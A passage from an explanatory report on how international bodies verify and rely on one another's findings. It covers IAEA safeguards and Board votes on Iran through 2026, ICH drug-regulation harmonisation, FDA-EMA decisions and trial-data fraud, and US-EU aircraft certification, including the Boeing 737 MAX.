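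The secretariat, the IAEA's staff, replied in detail in 2014. It explained that the approach gave it no new legal rights and applied to every state with a safeguards agreement. It said it would assess the credibility of outside information, compare it with its own inspection results, and give the state a chance to resolve inconsistencies. The agency's statute invites members to share information that might help it. Refusing to use such information would have left the agency much as it was in Iraq before 1991.

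The Niger letters offer some support for the secretariat, since the agency spotted the forgery in intelligence that governments had given it. In Iran, the agency's own inspectors collected the uranium particles. Laboratory analysis cannot rule out sabotage, but a saboteur would have had to contaminate three separate sites, and Iran had cleared or demolished parts of them. The claims about neutron sources and explosive tests are harder for outsiders to judge because they seem to rest heavily on Iranian documents that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Russia's objection has some merit on those claims, because other governments depend on the secretariat's judgement of whether the documents are genuine and what they mean.

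### The Board's finding and the attacks

The secretariat draws the yearly safeguards conclusions, but the Board votes on whether a state has broken its agreement. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, as the BBC's *Global watchdog finds Iran failing to meet nuclear obligations* reported.

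On the same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the inspectors never went. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

Iran has since accused the attackers of using the Board's work as a pretext. Press TV (2025), an Iranian state broadcaster, made this charge about the resolution, which it said was the product of Western and Israeli pressure. The resolution probably did not cause the attack, since an operation on that scale takes much longer than a day to prepare. The timing still makes the suspicion understandable, and the resolution may have made the attack easier to defend in public. The Director General's report gave weak support to a claim that Iran was about to build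 a bomb, because its evidence of weapons work was more than twenty years old. It did warn that Iran was rapidly producing uranium enriched to near weapons grade, but Iran had declared that stock and the IAEA was monitoring it.

### From partial access to almost none

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending co-operation with the IAEA. The agency maintained that a state could not suspend its safeguards agreement, and at the end of July it reminded Iran that verification of the highly enriched uranium was overdue under the one-month goal. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in late August. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, including a report from Iran on the bombed sites.

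Iran admitted inspectors to several undamaged facilities but did not provide that report. Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of earlier UN resolutions requiring Iran to stop enrichment, a step Iran considers invalid. On 20 November the Board called on Iran to comply fully and to provide information about its uranium. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the vote was 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions, with China, Niger and Russia opposed. Iran responded by formally ending the Cairo agreement.

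The IAEA reported on 27 February 2026 that inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities left undamaged by the June attacks at least once since then. The other was a power station in early construction that held no nuclear material. Iran had not allowed access to any bombed facility. It had written that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under continuing threats, and Grossi had replied that it could not make co-operation conditional on those threats ending. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

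On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva the day before, and technical talks were due in Vienna the following week. The IAEA stopped all verification in Iran after the attack, and its inspectors have since returned only to Bushehr, in June and September. The agency has therefore lost most of the access it had regained.

### The report to the Security Council

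The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board waited fifteen months. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States said that the Board had repeatedly delayed reporting to give Iran time to change course. Iran instead allowed no inspections in the three months before the September meeting.

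| Date | Board's decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Called for full compliance and information on the uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Restated the finding and demanded access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The June 2026 figures come from the IAEA, and the September figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Support for the resolutions grew slightly over the period, and Russia and China opposed every one.

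Iran's foreign ministry replied that there was no basis for a referral because Iran had not been non-compliant, and that the attacks had caused the alleged violations, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The attacks explain the loss of access since June 2025 better than they explain the original finding, which the Board made the day before the attacks began and based on particles that inspectors had collected years earlier.

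The Board had last reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. Russia and China joined the rest of the Council in imposing sanctions that December, but they would probably veto new ones now. A finding of non-compliance brings a case before the Council but does not oblige its members to act.

### What inspectors can verify now

Before the June 2025 attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. This included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, close to the 90% that counts as weapons grade. At 60%, that portion would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg and estimated the rest from operating records.

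The IAEA can no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, or whether enrichment continues. It has had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges since February 2021. Inspectors were due to visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, but the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The one place inspectors can still visit is Bushehr, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, among the least worrying material in the country.

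At the Board's meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States and its European partners accused Iran of "stonewalling", citing Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspections of the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

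Inspectors could not visit during the bombing because it was too dangerous, but Iran could send a written account of its uranium without admitting anyone. It has some reason to hesitate, since the account would show attackers where the uranium is stored if it leaked. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran has complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. But Albright and his co-authors note that the IAEA found conclusive evidence that Iran had itself obtained the agency's confidential documents, including questions that inspectors intended to ask.

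Even if Iran admits inspectors now, they will have to find the uranium and measure it again, perhaps in collapsed tunnels, rather than continue from their old records. If they find less than 440.9 kg, they will need to establish how much the bombing buried or scattered before they can say whether Iran removed any.

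## Why do drug regulators accept the same evidence but decide separately?

Drug regulators depend mainly on evidence from the company whose medicine they are judging, whereas nuclear inspectors collect much of their own. A company that wants to sell a medicine designs the trials, pays for them and submits the results, and the regulator in each market decides whether the results justify approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes that decision. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives a scientific opinion, and the European Commission makes the legal decision, nearly always following that opinion.

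ICH's guidelines settle how companies should produce the evidence, but not how much benefit a drug must offer or how much risk is acceptable in return.

### Why regulators and companies founded ICH

Before 1990, each country set its own requirements. A company whose animal studies and trials satisfied American officials might have to repeat some of them for Japanese officials. The US National Academies explain that such differences can force companies to run extra trials, which raises the cost of medicines and delays patients' access to them. Repeating studies also exposes more people and animals to an experimental drug to answer a question already settled.

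In April 1990, regulators and drug companies from the United States, the EU and Japan set up ICH to reduce this duplication. Each region was represented by its regulator and its association of research-based companies, according to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication*. The "C" stood for "Conference" until 2015, when ICH became a non-profit association under Swiss law and opened its membership to the rest of the world.

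ICH had 25 members and 43 observers by June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). Its members now include the regulators of China, Brazil, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, and associations of companies that make biotechnology products, generic drugs and over-the-counter medicines. The World Health Organization has been an observer from the start. Fernand Sauer, a former head of EMA, recalls in the anniversary volume that the founding regulators thought the WHO was best placed to represent patients. Patients' organisations can apply to become observers, but they have no vote.

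### The five steps of a guideline

Any ICH member or observer can propose a subject for a guideline. The Assembly, which includes all members, decides whether to take it up, and regulators and industry then nominate experts to form a working group. In May 2021, ICH had 759 experts in 34 such groups.

The guideline on good clinical practice, E6, shows how the process works. It covers how to run a trial on human participants. ICH finished the original in 1996 and amended it in 2016. The current version, E6(R3), is the third revision. ICH completed its principles and Annex 1, which apply to trials in general, before Annex 2, which covers less conventional designs. The dates in the table come from EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026).

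| Step | What happens | Who takes part | Principles and Annex 1 | Annex 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts agree on a draft | Regulators and industry | Before May 2023 | Before November 2024 |
| 2a | Members confirm that they agree on the draft | Regulators and industry | 19 May 2023 | 6 November 2024 |
| 2b | Members adopt the draft for consultation | Regulators only | 19 May 2023 | 6 November 2024 |
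| 3 | Regulators invite public comments and the working group revises the text | Anyone may comment | EU: May to September 2023 | EU: November 2024 to February 2025 |
| 4 | Members adopt the final guideline | Regulators only | 6 January 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| 5 | Each regulator puts the guideline into effect | Each regulator separately | EU: 23 July 2025 | EU: 15 January 2027 |

Industry helps write the guidelines but cannot adopt them. The Assembly normally decides by consensus. If consensus fails, only the regulators vote on a guideline or new topic, although they must consider industry's views in good faith.

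Much of the negotiation happens informally. The working groups meet in person for a week twice a year, and in the evenings the members of each delegation discuss which groups are stuck. In each group, one expert leads the scientific discussion, and a separate chair from a regulator keeps the group to the procedure and timetable. ICH added the chair after its 2015 reform so that the scientific lead could concentrate on finding agreement.

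ICH cannot make law. EMA's committee for human medicines adopts each finished guideline as a European guideline, and the FDA issues it as guidance to industry. But a regulator that wants to join ICH should already have implemented E6 and two guidelines on manufacturing and stability. After joining, it must submit a plan to implement five more within five years.

ICH also commissions surveys of whether regulators apply its guidelines as written. In the 2024 survey, regulators' and companies' accounts largely matched, according to EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*.

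### What a trial must do

The stated aim of E6(R3) is to make it easier for regulators to accept the same trial data. The guideline's phrase "mutual acceptance" refers to the data and does not commit any regulator to approving the drug.

Suppose a company wants to test a blood-pressure drug at sixty hospitals in Europe, America and Japan. It first writes a protocol, a detailed plan of whom it will treat, what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. An ethics committee must approve the protocol before any patient enrols. The guideline recommends that the committee have at least five members, including one whose main interest lies outside medicine and one with no connection to the hospital. Only members who are independent of the company and of the doctor running the trial should vote.

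Each patient, or a legal representative, must then give informed consent. The company must make the drug to recognised manufacturing standards, and the staff must have suitable training. The patients should also resemble the people who will take the drug, because regulators could learn little about its effects on women of seventy from a trial that enrolled only healthy men of forty.

The company should decide in advance which data matter most and concentrate its checks on them. In this example, it should check the blood-pressure readings that determine the result more carefully than the patients' heights. The hospitals and the company must keep records that allow an inspector to trace a figure in the final report back to a patient's file, and regulators can demand to see them. The company should also register the trial publicly and post the results, which makes it harder to hide a failed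 trial.

Companies often hire contract research organisations to run trials or analyse samples. Under E6(R3), the company may do this but remains responsible for the quality and integrity of the data.

Annex 2 extends these rules to trials that collect data in patients' homes, take place within ordinary medical care, or use existing health records. Companies had been running such trials for years before ICH adopted the annex in 2026, which shows that harmonised guidelines can lag behind practice.

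A trial can meet all these conditions and still fail to persuade a regulator. E6(R3) covers how to run the trial, but not how large a fall in blood pressure would justify the side effects. Regulators may also question whether results from one population apply to another, and Japanese regulators often want to see separate figures for Japanese patients. ICH adopted another guideline in 2017 on designing trials that span several regions, partly to deal with this problem.

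### The common application format

Regulators once wanted the same studies arranged in different ways, so a company had to reassemble its application for each market. In 2000, ICH agreed on a standard arrangement, the common technical document. It has five modules:

1. Administrative forms and proposed labelling, which differ by region
2. Summaries of the evidence
3. The drug's chemistry and manufacture
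4. Laboratory and animal studies
5. Reports of the trials in people

An electronic version followed in 2003, and the FDA notes that regulators in all ICH regions accept it. ICH is still revising the format. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2025) reports that in May 2025 ICH members endorsed a draft that would change how companies present quality information in the second and third modules.

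The format makes it easier for two regulators to discuss a drug, because each can find the same trial report in the same place. But they may still have different evidence. A company that applies in Europe six months after applying in America may include results that did not exist when the American reviewers started.

### Checking that the data are genuine

An application can look orderly and still include data from invented patients, so regulators send inspectors to a sample of the hospitals, companies and laboratories involved. They often choose those that enrolled many patients or reported surprising results.

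At a hospital, an inspector picks some participants and opens their medical files. The files should show that these people exist, that they qualified for the trial, and that they signed the consent form before receiving the drug. The inspector also compares the readings in the files with those in the application. Computer systems should log who changed a value and when, which may reveal that someone later altered the results to make them look better.

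The EMA and the FDA have shared information about these inspections since 2009 and have carried out some jointly, but each still decides for itself whether to trust a trial. Each can visit only a small share of the hospitals that contribute data, so no official checks most of the figures in an application against the original records.

### Relying on each other's factory inspections

For drug factories, the United States and the EU went further and agreed to use each other's inspection findings. Their first attempt, in the 1998 trade agreement, never came into operation. They tried again in May 2014 and began auditing each other's supervisory systems, according to ChemDiv's *US and EU enter Mutual Recognition Agreement for drug manufacturing inspections*.

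The auditors assessed inspectorates rather than individual factories, checking whether the other side had the capability, staff and procedures to inspect as well as their own authorities did. The EU had only one American agency to assess, the FDA, and the European Commission confirmed its capability in June 2017. EMA's *Two additional countries to benefit from EU-US mutual recognition agreement for inspections* explains that European authorities have been able to rely on the FDA's inspection results since 1 November 2017.

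The FDA's assessment took much longer, just over five years, because it had to assess 28 member states individually. The agreement, signed in 2017, could be terminated if the FDA had not finished by 15 July 2019, although RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact* notes that late paperwork from the EU could extend the deadline. The FDA recognised Slovakia, the last country, on 11 July.

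The agreement covered factories in the United States and the EU that made certain human medicines, but initially left out vaccines and products made from blood plasma. European importers no longer had to retest batches that a company had made and tested in the United States. A qualified person in the EU still had to certify each batch before release, according to the Finnish regulator Fimea's *The EU and the USA reach a milestone on the mutual recognition* (2019). The agreement also covered inspections before a drug's approval, but the FDA expected these to need extra coordination.

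Officials call this a mutual recognition agreement, but it is closer to reciprocal acceptance. A good inspection report does not oblige the other side to approve a drug, and each authority can still send its own inspectors. The two sides have no equivalent agreement for inspections of clinical trials.

Co-operation on factories remains uneven elsewhere. Members of a wider group of regulators that co-operate on inspecting makers of active ingredients readily share their inspection plans but have made only moderate progress in sharing reports. According to RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort*, the number of joint inspections also fell by half from the previous reporting period.

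### How often American and European regulators agree

Officials from EMA and the FDA compared their agencies' decisions on 107 new medicine applications between 2014 and 2016. They worked mostly from the assessment reports in which each agency publishes its reasons. EMA reported that the decisions matched more than 90% of the time.

The FDA and EMA resolved some of their early disagreements. *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA initially turned down eight drugs that EMA supported, and EMA initially turned down one that the FDA approved. After companies resubmitted applications or asked for re-examination, the agencies disagreed on only two of 107 drugs, for a final agreement rate of about 98%.

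The study also examined cases in which both agencies approved a drug but on different terms, such as for a wider group of patients. The most common reason for any of these differences was that the agencies reached different conclusions about whether the drug worked, followed by their having different clinical data. Companies usually applied to the FDA first, so EMA often saw additional trials or longer follow-up. When the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, it did so mostly because the company had supplied data that EMA had already received during its first review.

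EMA and the FDA reached different final decisions on two drugs, both of which EMA supported: corifollitropin alfa, a fertility treatment, and ataluren, a treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. EMA's *Translarna* (ataluren's brand name) reports that a later trial failed to show a benefit in the patients whom researchers expected to gain most. EMA then recommended against renewing ataluren's authorisation, so the FDA's caution looks justified in that case.

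The 98% figure is impressive but probably overstates agreement a little. The authors were assessing their own agencies, over a short period, and compared only applications that both agencies had considered. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) counted 347 new drugs that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023, 185 that only the FDA approved and 42 that only EMA approved. The drugs with only one approval show how much a comparison of shared applications leaves out, but they don't measure disagreement, because a company may never have applied to the other agency or may still have been waiting for a decision.

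Regulators also agree less when the evidence is at an early stage. Both agencies run programmes that give promising drugs extra support during development. *Considering Global Development* found that they made the same decision on 63.6% of the 176 products that companies had submitted to both. It examined 58 disagreements more closely, and the data differed in only seven. Some of the others came from differences in the programmes' rules or in the treatments already available in each region.

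Even when regulators approve the same drug, their reasoning may differ. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster route and other regulators approved later. In 19 of 28 European approvals, the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed on at least one part of the analysis.

### Aducanumab

The best-known case of regulators making opposite decisions on the same trials is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from the American company Biogen. It removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Biogen tested it in two identically designed trials, each with more than 1,600 patients. In March 2019 the company stopped both early because an interim analysis predicted they would fail.

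Biogen then analysed a fuller set of data. In one trial, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other, the high dose had no benefit. The drug clearly reduced plaque in both trials. About a third of the patients on the high dose developed brain swelling, which usually caused no symptoms but could be serious.

In November 2020, the FDA asked eleven outside advisers whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway. It used accelerated approval, which allows it to rely on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, provided the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA chose the reduction in plaque as that measure.

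EMA's committee recommended refusal that December. It found that the main trials conflicted, that nobody had established a link between less plaque and better health, and that the drug was not safe enough given the swelling and bleeding seen on brain scans. Japanese regulators, also reviewing the drug at the time, asked for more data. Biogen withdrew its European application in 2022 and abandoned the drug in 2024.

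The agencies agreed about what had happened to the patients and to the plaque, but disagreed about whether the plaque was a good enough guide to the patients' future. American law made it easier to approve the drug based on its effect on plaque, but that does not fully explain the difference, because the EU can also conditionally approve drugs with incomplete evidence. A congressional investigation later criticised the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen during the review. Separate decisions limited the damage, because the FDA's approval did not extend to Europe.

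The FDA gave full approval to a related drug, Leqembi, in 2023, but EMA's committee rejected it in July 2024. The companies behind it appealed, and the committee reversed its decision, which PharmaVoice describes as unusual. The committee supported the drug for a narrower group of patients with a lower genetic risk of brain swelling and bleeding.

### Industry influence on the guidelines

Critics have long worried that companies help write the rules for testing their own products. The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in 2002 that ICH had relaxed some safety tests and presented the change as scientific progress. One was the test for long-term toxicity in non-rodent animals. American officials had generally wanted twelve-month studies, while Europeans accepted six months, and ICH settled on nine.

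In its defence, ICH said its experts had looked at studies of different lengths that companies had run on past drugs, and had concluded that nine months would usually be enough. This is a reasonable way to decide how long a test should be. The decision also meant that American regulators accepted a shorter test than before, which saved companies money.

Academic researchers have made a different complaint about E6. In 2016, a group from 22 countries objected in an open letter that ICH had written the rules with too little input from people who run trials outside industry, and that the rules imposed needless paperwork on these people. ICH responded with a plan to rewrite the guideline and consult more widely. EMA, for example, held a workshop with patients and health professionals in June 2020, three years before the draft of E6(R3) appeared.

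ICH also cites its voting rules. Its Steering Committee, which included industry representatives, approved the original E6 in 1996. The committee agreed in 2012 to give regulators the final say over guidelines, and by 2016 only the regulatory members were adopting amendments.

The change matters, but the vote may be less important than it looks, because as of 2021 members had approved every new topic by consensus, without a vote. Companies can still shape a guideline during drafting, and they have more staff and money for this work than patients' groups do. But companies also know things about making and testing drugs that regulators need to learn. Regulators can still reject any drug, even if its maker followed the guidelines closely.

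### Falsified trial data

Fraud is a more direct threat, and much of it has been found in studies of generic drugs. The maker of a generic does not have to repeat the original trials. It usually tests its version on a few dozen healthy volunteers to show that the drug reaches the same level in their blood as the original. Many makers hire contract research organisations to run these studies, so one dishonest firm can supply the evidence for hundreds of products.

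In 2014, French inspectors found that staff at a Hyderabad site of GVK Biosciences, an Indian contract research firm, had manipulated volunteers' electrocardiograms (heart tracings). The practice seemed to have gone on for at least five years. EMA reviewed more than 1,000 medicines tested at the site, counting each strength and form separately. In January 2015 it recommended suspending about 700 of them. It allowed more than 300 to stay on the market because other data supported them.

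GVK disputed the findings about the heart tracings, and India's government sided with the company. In August 2015, the government postponed trade talks with the EU because of the suspensions. EMA had no evidence that any of the medicines were harmful or ineffective.

Other cases followed. In 2016 the FDA announced that Semler Research, a firm in Bangalore, had substituted and manipulated volunteers' blood samples. The World Health Organization had also found problems there, and EMA recommended suspending medicines that relied on the firm's studies. In 2023, after a Spanish inspection, EMA recommended suspending many generics tested by Synapse Labs in Pune. The problem has also occurred in the United States, where the FDA found in 2011 that staff at Cetero Research in Houston had falsified laboratory records.

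Inspectors did uncover these frauds, and regulators then acted on a large scale. The companies that hired the contractors remained responsible for the data and lost sales when regulators suspended their products. But the companies and the regulators' reviewers had accepted the Hyderabad records for years. A contractor willing to forge a heart tracing can also forge the paperwork that good clinical practice requires, and a reviewer in an office has little chance of noticing. The common format and rules made such studies easier to use in many countries, but detecting fraud still depended on an inspector visiting the right site and looking at the original records.

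## How does one aviation authority rely on another's certificate?

Aviation authorities leave much more of the work to one another than drug regulators, who each review a new medicine themselves even when they rely on another country's factory inspections. Once the FAA has certified an American aircraft, EASA approves the same design without repeating most of the checks, and the FAA does the same for European aircraft.

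### The Chicago Convention

The basic rule is Article 33 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. It requires countries to recognise a certificate of airworthiness from the country where an aircraft is registered, provided the requirements behind the certificate are at least as strict as the international minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets this minimum, quotes the article in *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*.

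A certificate of airworthiness covers an individual aircraft. It allows an American-registered jet to land in Paris, but does not allow a French airline to buy the jet and register it in France. For that, EASA must have approved the design by issuing a type certificate. Validation means approving a design that another authority has already certified. Article 33 does not cover designs, so countries make separate agreements about validation.

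### The US–EU agreement

The United States and the EU, where Boeing and Airbus are based, signed their agreement in 2008. It took effect in May 2011 and largely replaced older agreements between the United States and 15 European countries. It provides for reciprocal acceptance rather than full mutual recognition.

The detailed rules are in the FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. The latest version listed in the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* is Revision 7, which took effect in November 2023, with an amendment from June 2025.

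To benefit from the agreement, a company must apply first to the authority on its own side of the Atlantic. Boeing therefore can't take a difficult design to EASA first in the hope of an easier review.

The FAA and EASA keep their own standards, each stricter than the other on some points. The FAA therefore checks an American aircraft against American rules and, on EASA's behalf, against most of the European ones. EASA gives these findings the same weight as its own.

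Both authorities also let approved people or companies in the industry make some findings for them. Article 4 of the agreement (EASA's *Consolidated Version of the Agreement Between the USA and the EU*, 2025) makes these findings as valid as those of the authority's own staff. If a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA finds that a part meets a requirement, that finding counts in Europe too.

### Three routes to approval

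Suppose an American company designs a new business jet and a customer in Germany wants to buy one. The FAA certifies the jet first. EASA then has three ways to approve the design and any later changes to it.

| Route | What it covers | What EASA does | Limit on EASA's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor changes, most repair designs, and basic major changes that need no new or revised certificate | Nothing, because the FAA's approval already counts in Europe | No application and no fee |
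| Streamlined validation | Basic changes that need a new or revised certificate; most new piston engines and propellers | Checks that the application is complete and issues its own certificate | 4 hours of work within 15 working days for a change; 8 hours within 20 working days for a new type certificate |
| Technical validation | New aircraft designs and non-basic changes | Examines selected topics and issues its own certificate | 25% of the actions needed for a full certification |

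The new jet goes through technical validation. If the company later moves a reading light, EASA accepts the FAA's approval of the change without an application. A new model of the jet that uses only familiar technology can go through a streamlined validation. A new kind of flight-control system would need another technical validation.

A major change is non-basic if it meets any of ten criteria. These include technology that is new to EASA, a novel use of existing technology, and a new method of showing that the design meets the rules. A new exemption, a new special condition, or any subject on EASA's published list of safety concerns also counts. Other criteria cover noise, emissions and information for pilot training.

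The FAA decides whether a change is basic. If EASA disagrees, it can mark the case for a later audit, but meanwhile it must follow the FAA's classification. This avoids much argument over routine changes, but it also makes EASA depend on the FAA to notice when a change is not routine.

### What EASA may examine

For a technical validation, the FAA sends EASA a description of the jet, the rules it must meet, and a checklist of how the company has shown or will show that it meets them. The package also lists any exemptions and describes novel or unusual features. EASA has 10 working days to acknowledge the application and 30 to ask for anything missing.

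EASA then writes a work plan listing the topics it wants to examine. Each topic must fall under the non-basic criteria, and the FAA is supposed to challenge any that doesn't. For topics outside the plan, the FAA checks compliance with the European rules, and EASA does no technical review beyond getting to know the aircraft.

EASA's engineers attend briefings on the design, normally with the FAA present, and its pilots usually fly a new aircraft. The flights help the pilots learn how the aircraft handles and may reveal a problem late in the process, but EASA is not allowed to use them to repeat the FAA's tests. If the engineers want to read a test report, they must give a reason and get approval from EASA's management. The usual reasons are that the topic is new to EASA or that a similar feature contributed to an accident.

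Overall, a validation may involve no more than a quarter of the work of a full certification. If certifying the jet from scratch would take EASA 400 separate actions, EASA may take no more than 100 to validate it and may charge no more than a quarter of the full certification fee.

EASA publishes a list of concerns, called Safety Emphasis Items, that it may examine on any aircraft of a certain class. A subject can go on the list because one authority has little experience with a rule, the two authorities interpret a rule differently, or there is a known safety problem. The FAA has its own list for European aircraft. Both authorities are supposed to revise their lists often, with the aim of shortening them.

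When EASA has finished its review, the FAA confirms in writing that the jet meets the European requirements, and EASA issues its type certificate. The company can also apply to both authorities at the start, so that it learns what EASA requires while the design is still fairly cheap to change.

### What EASA may refuse

EASA has little power to refuse a basic change, because it must accept the FAA's statement that the design complies. It has much more power over a new aircraft. EASA decides which European requirements apply, can add special conditions, and can require changes to the design or the manuals before it issues a certificate. If the two authorities interpret a rule differently, EASA's interpretation prevails for European rules and the FAA's for American ones.

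Even after approving a design, EASA can still act against a danger or suspend its acceptance of disputed findings.

### How the authorities maintain trust

The FAA and EASA began reciprocal acceptance only after deciding that their certification systems were compatible enough. Each side recognised the other's existing arrangements for delegating work to industry, but any new kind of delegation has to go through a confidence-building process first.

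The authorities then check each other's work through audits. Every year, for example, the FAA gives EASA a list of approvals that took effect in Europe without review, and EASA selects some to examine. Sampling will miss some mistakes. If the FAA has wrongly classified one change in fifty as basic and EASA audits fifty changes at random, EASA has about a 64% chance of picking at least one of the mistakes, and the auditor still has to recognise it.

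The audits mainly help the authorities improve future classifications and training. An audit cannot reopen an approval unless it reveals an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules. Each authority may also send observers to the other's internal audits.

The FAA and EASA must tell each other about significant changes to their legal duties, organisation, rules and delegation to industry. Either can then ask for a meeting to discuss whether the procedures need to change. They also exchange reports of failures and defects, as the FAA's *Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* sets out.

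If the two project managers disagree about an aircraft, they refer the issue to their own managers, and it moves up one level at a time. It can reach the Certification Oversight Board, which the FAA and EASA run jointly, and then the Bilateral Oversight Board, which the FAA and the European Commission co-chair. The Bilateral Oversight Board decides by consensus. Problems that also affect Canada and Brazil can go to a management team from all four authorities.

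The Certification Oversight Board reviews yearly figures on how long validations take and how many hours of work and test flying they require, with the aim of reducing the validating authority's involvement. On 7 March 2019, the Bilateral Oversight Board confirmed that both authorities had achieved the planned reduction for one category of basic changes. Three days later, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The decision played no part in the crash, but the crash raised doubts about how far authorities should rely on one another.

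### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX is the fourth generation of the Boeing 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing applied for approval of the first MAX model in 2012, and the FAA granted it in March 2017 as an amendment to the existing type certificate. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which affected how it handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added software called MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s.

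MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could activate repeatedly (Engineering News, *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX to return*, 2021). This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

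The FAA delegated a high percentage of the approvals and findings on the MAX to a unit of Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international team's account of the certification, notes that most aviation authorities delegate work this way. The team thought this could be safe with enough supervision. But the FAA office supervising Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with important parts of the aircraft.

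The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing originally designed the software for high-speed turns, then adapted it for low speeds and made it much more aggressive without updating all the certification documents. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board responsible for training requirements did not fully understand the system.

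Foreign authorities had relied on the FAA's certificate, which was based partly on work by Boeing employees. EASA had validated the MAX, but its involvement in projects approved by the FAA had declined since 2011, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). A validating authority decides what to examine largely from what the certifying authority tells it, and the FAA was poorly placed to warn others about a feature that it did not understand.

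### The order of the groundings

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a revision of the flight manual to tell pilots what to do if the aircraft kept pushing its nose down, but no authority grounded the MAX. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. That estimate became public a year later, at a congressional hearing.

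Authorities responded much faster to the second crash, on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and EASA were among those that acted on 12 March, while the FAA still maintained it had no basis for grounding the MAX. Canada acted on 13 March, citing satellite tracking data that suggested similarities between the two flights. The United States grounded the aircraft a few hours later.

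This reversed the usual order, in which the authority that certified an aircraft identifies the danger and others follow. The authorities that acted first did not yet have a technical finding about the cause of the second crash, but they decided that two similar accidents in less than five months were enough reason to ground the aircraft until someone could explain them.

EASA's restrictions on the Boeing 737 MAX also covered foreign airlines that it authorises to fly to Europe. EASA's *Safety Directive 2021-01* (2021), on the aircraft's return to service, replaced a directive to these airlines dated 12 March 2019. In practice, the Chicago Convention's rule on recognising certificates did not stop countries from closing their airspace to the MAX.

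### The findings of the international review

The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review in 2019 to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, led the team. Its 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Indonesia, Canada and the EU. They met in person for four weeks in total, spent two of them reviewing documents held by Boeing, and submitted their findings in October 2019.

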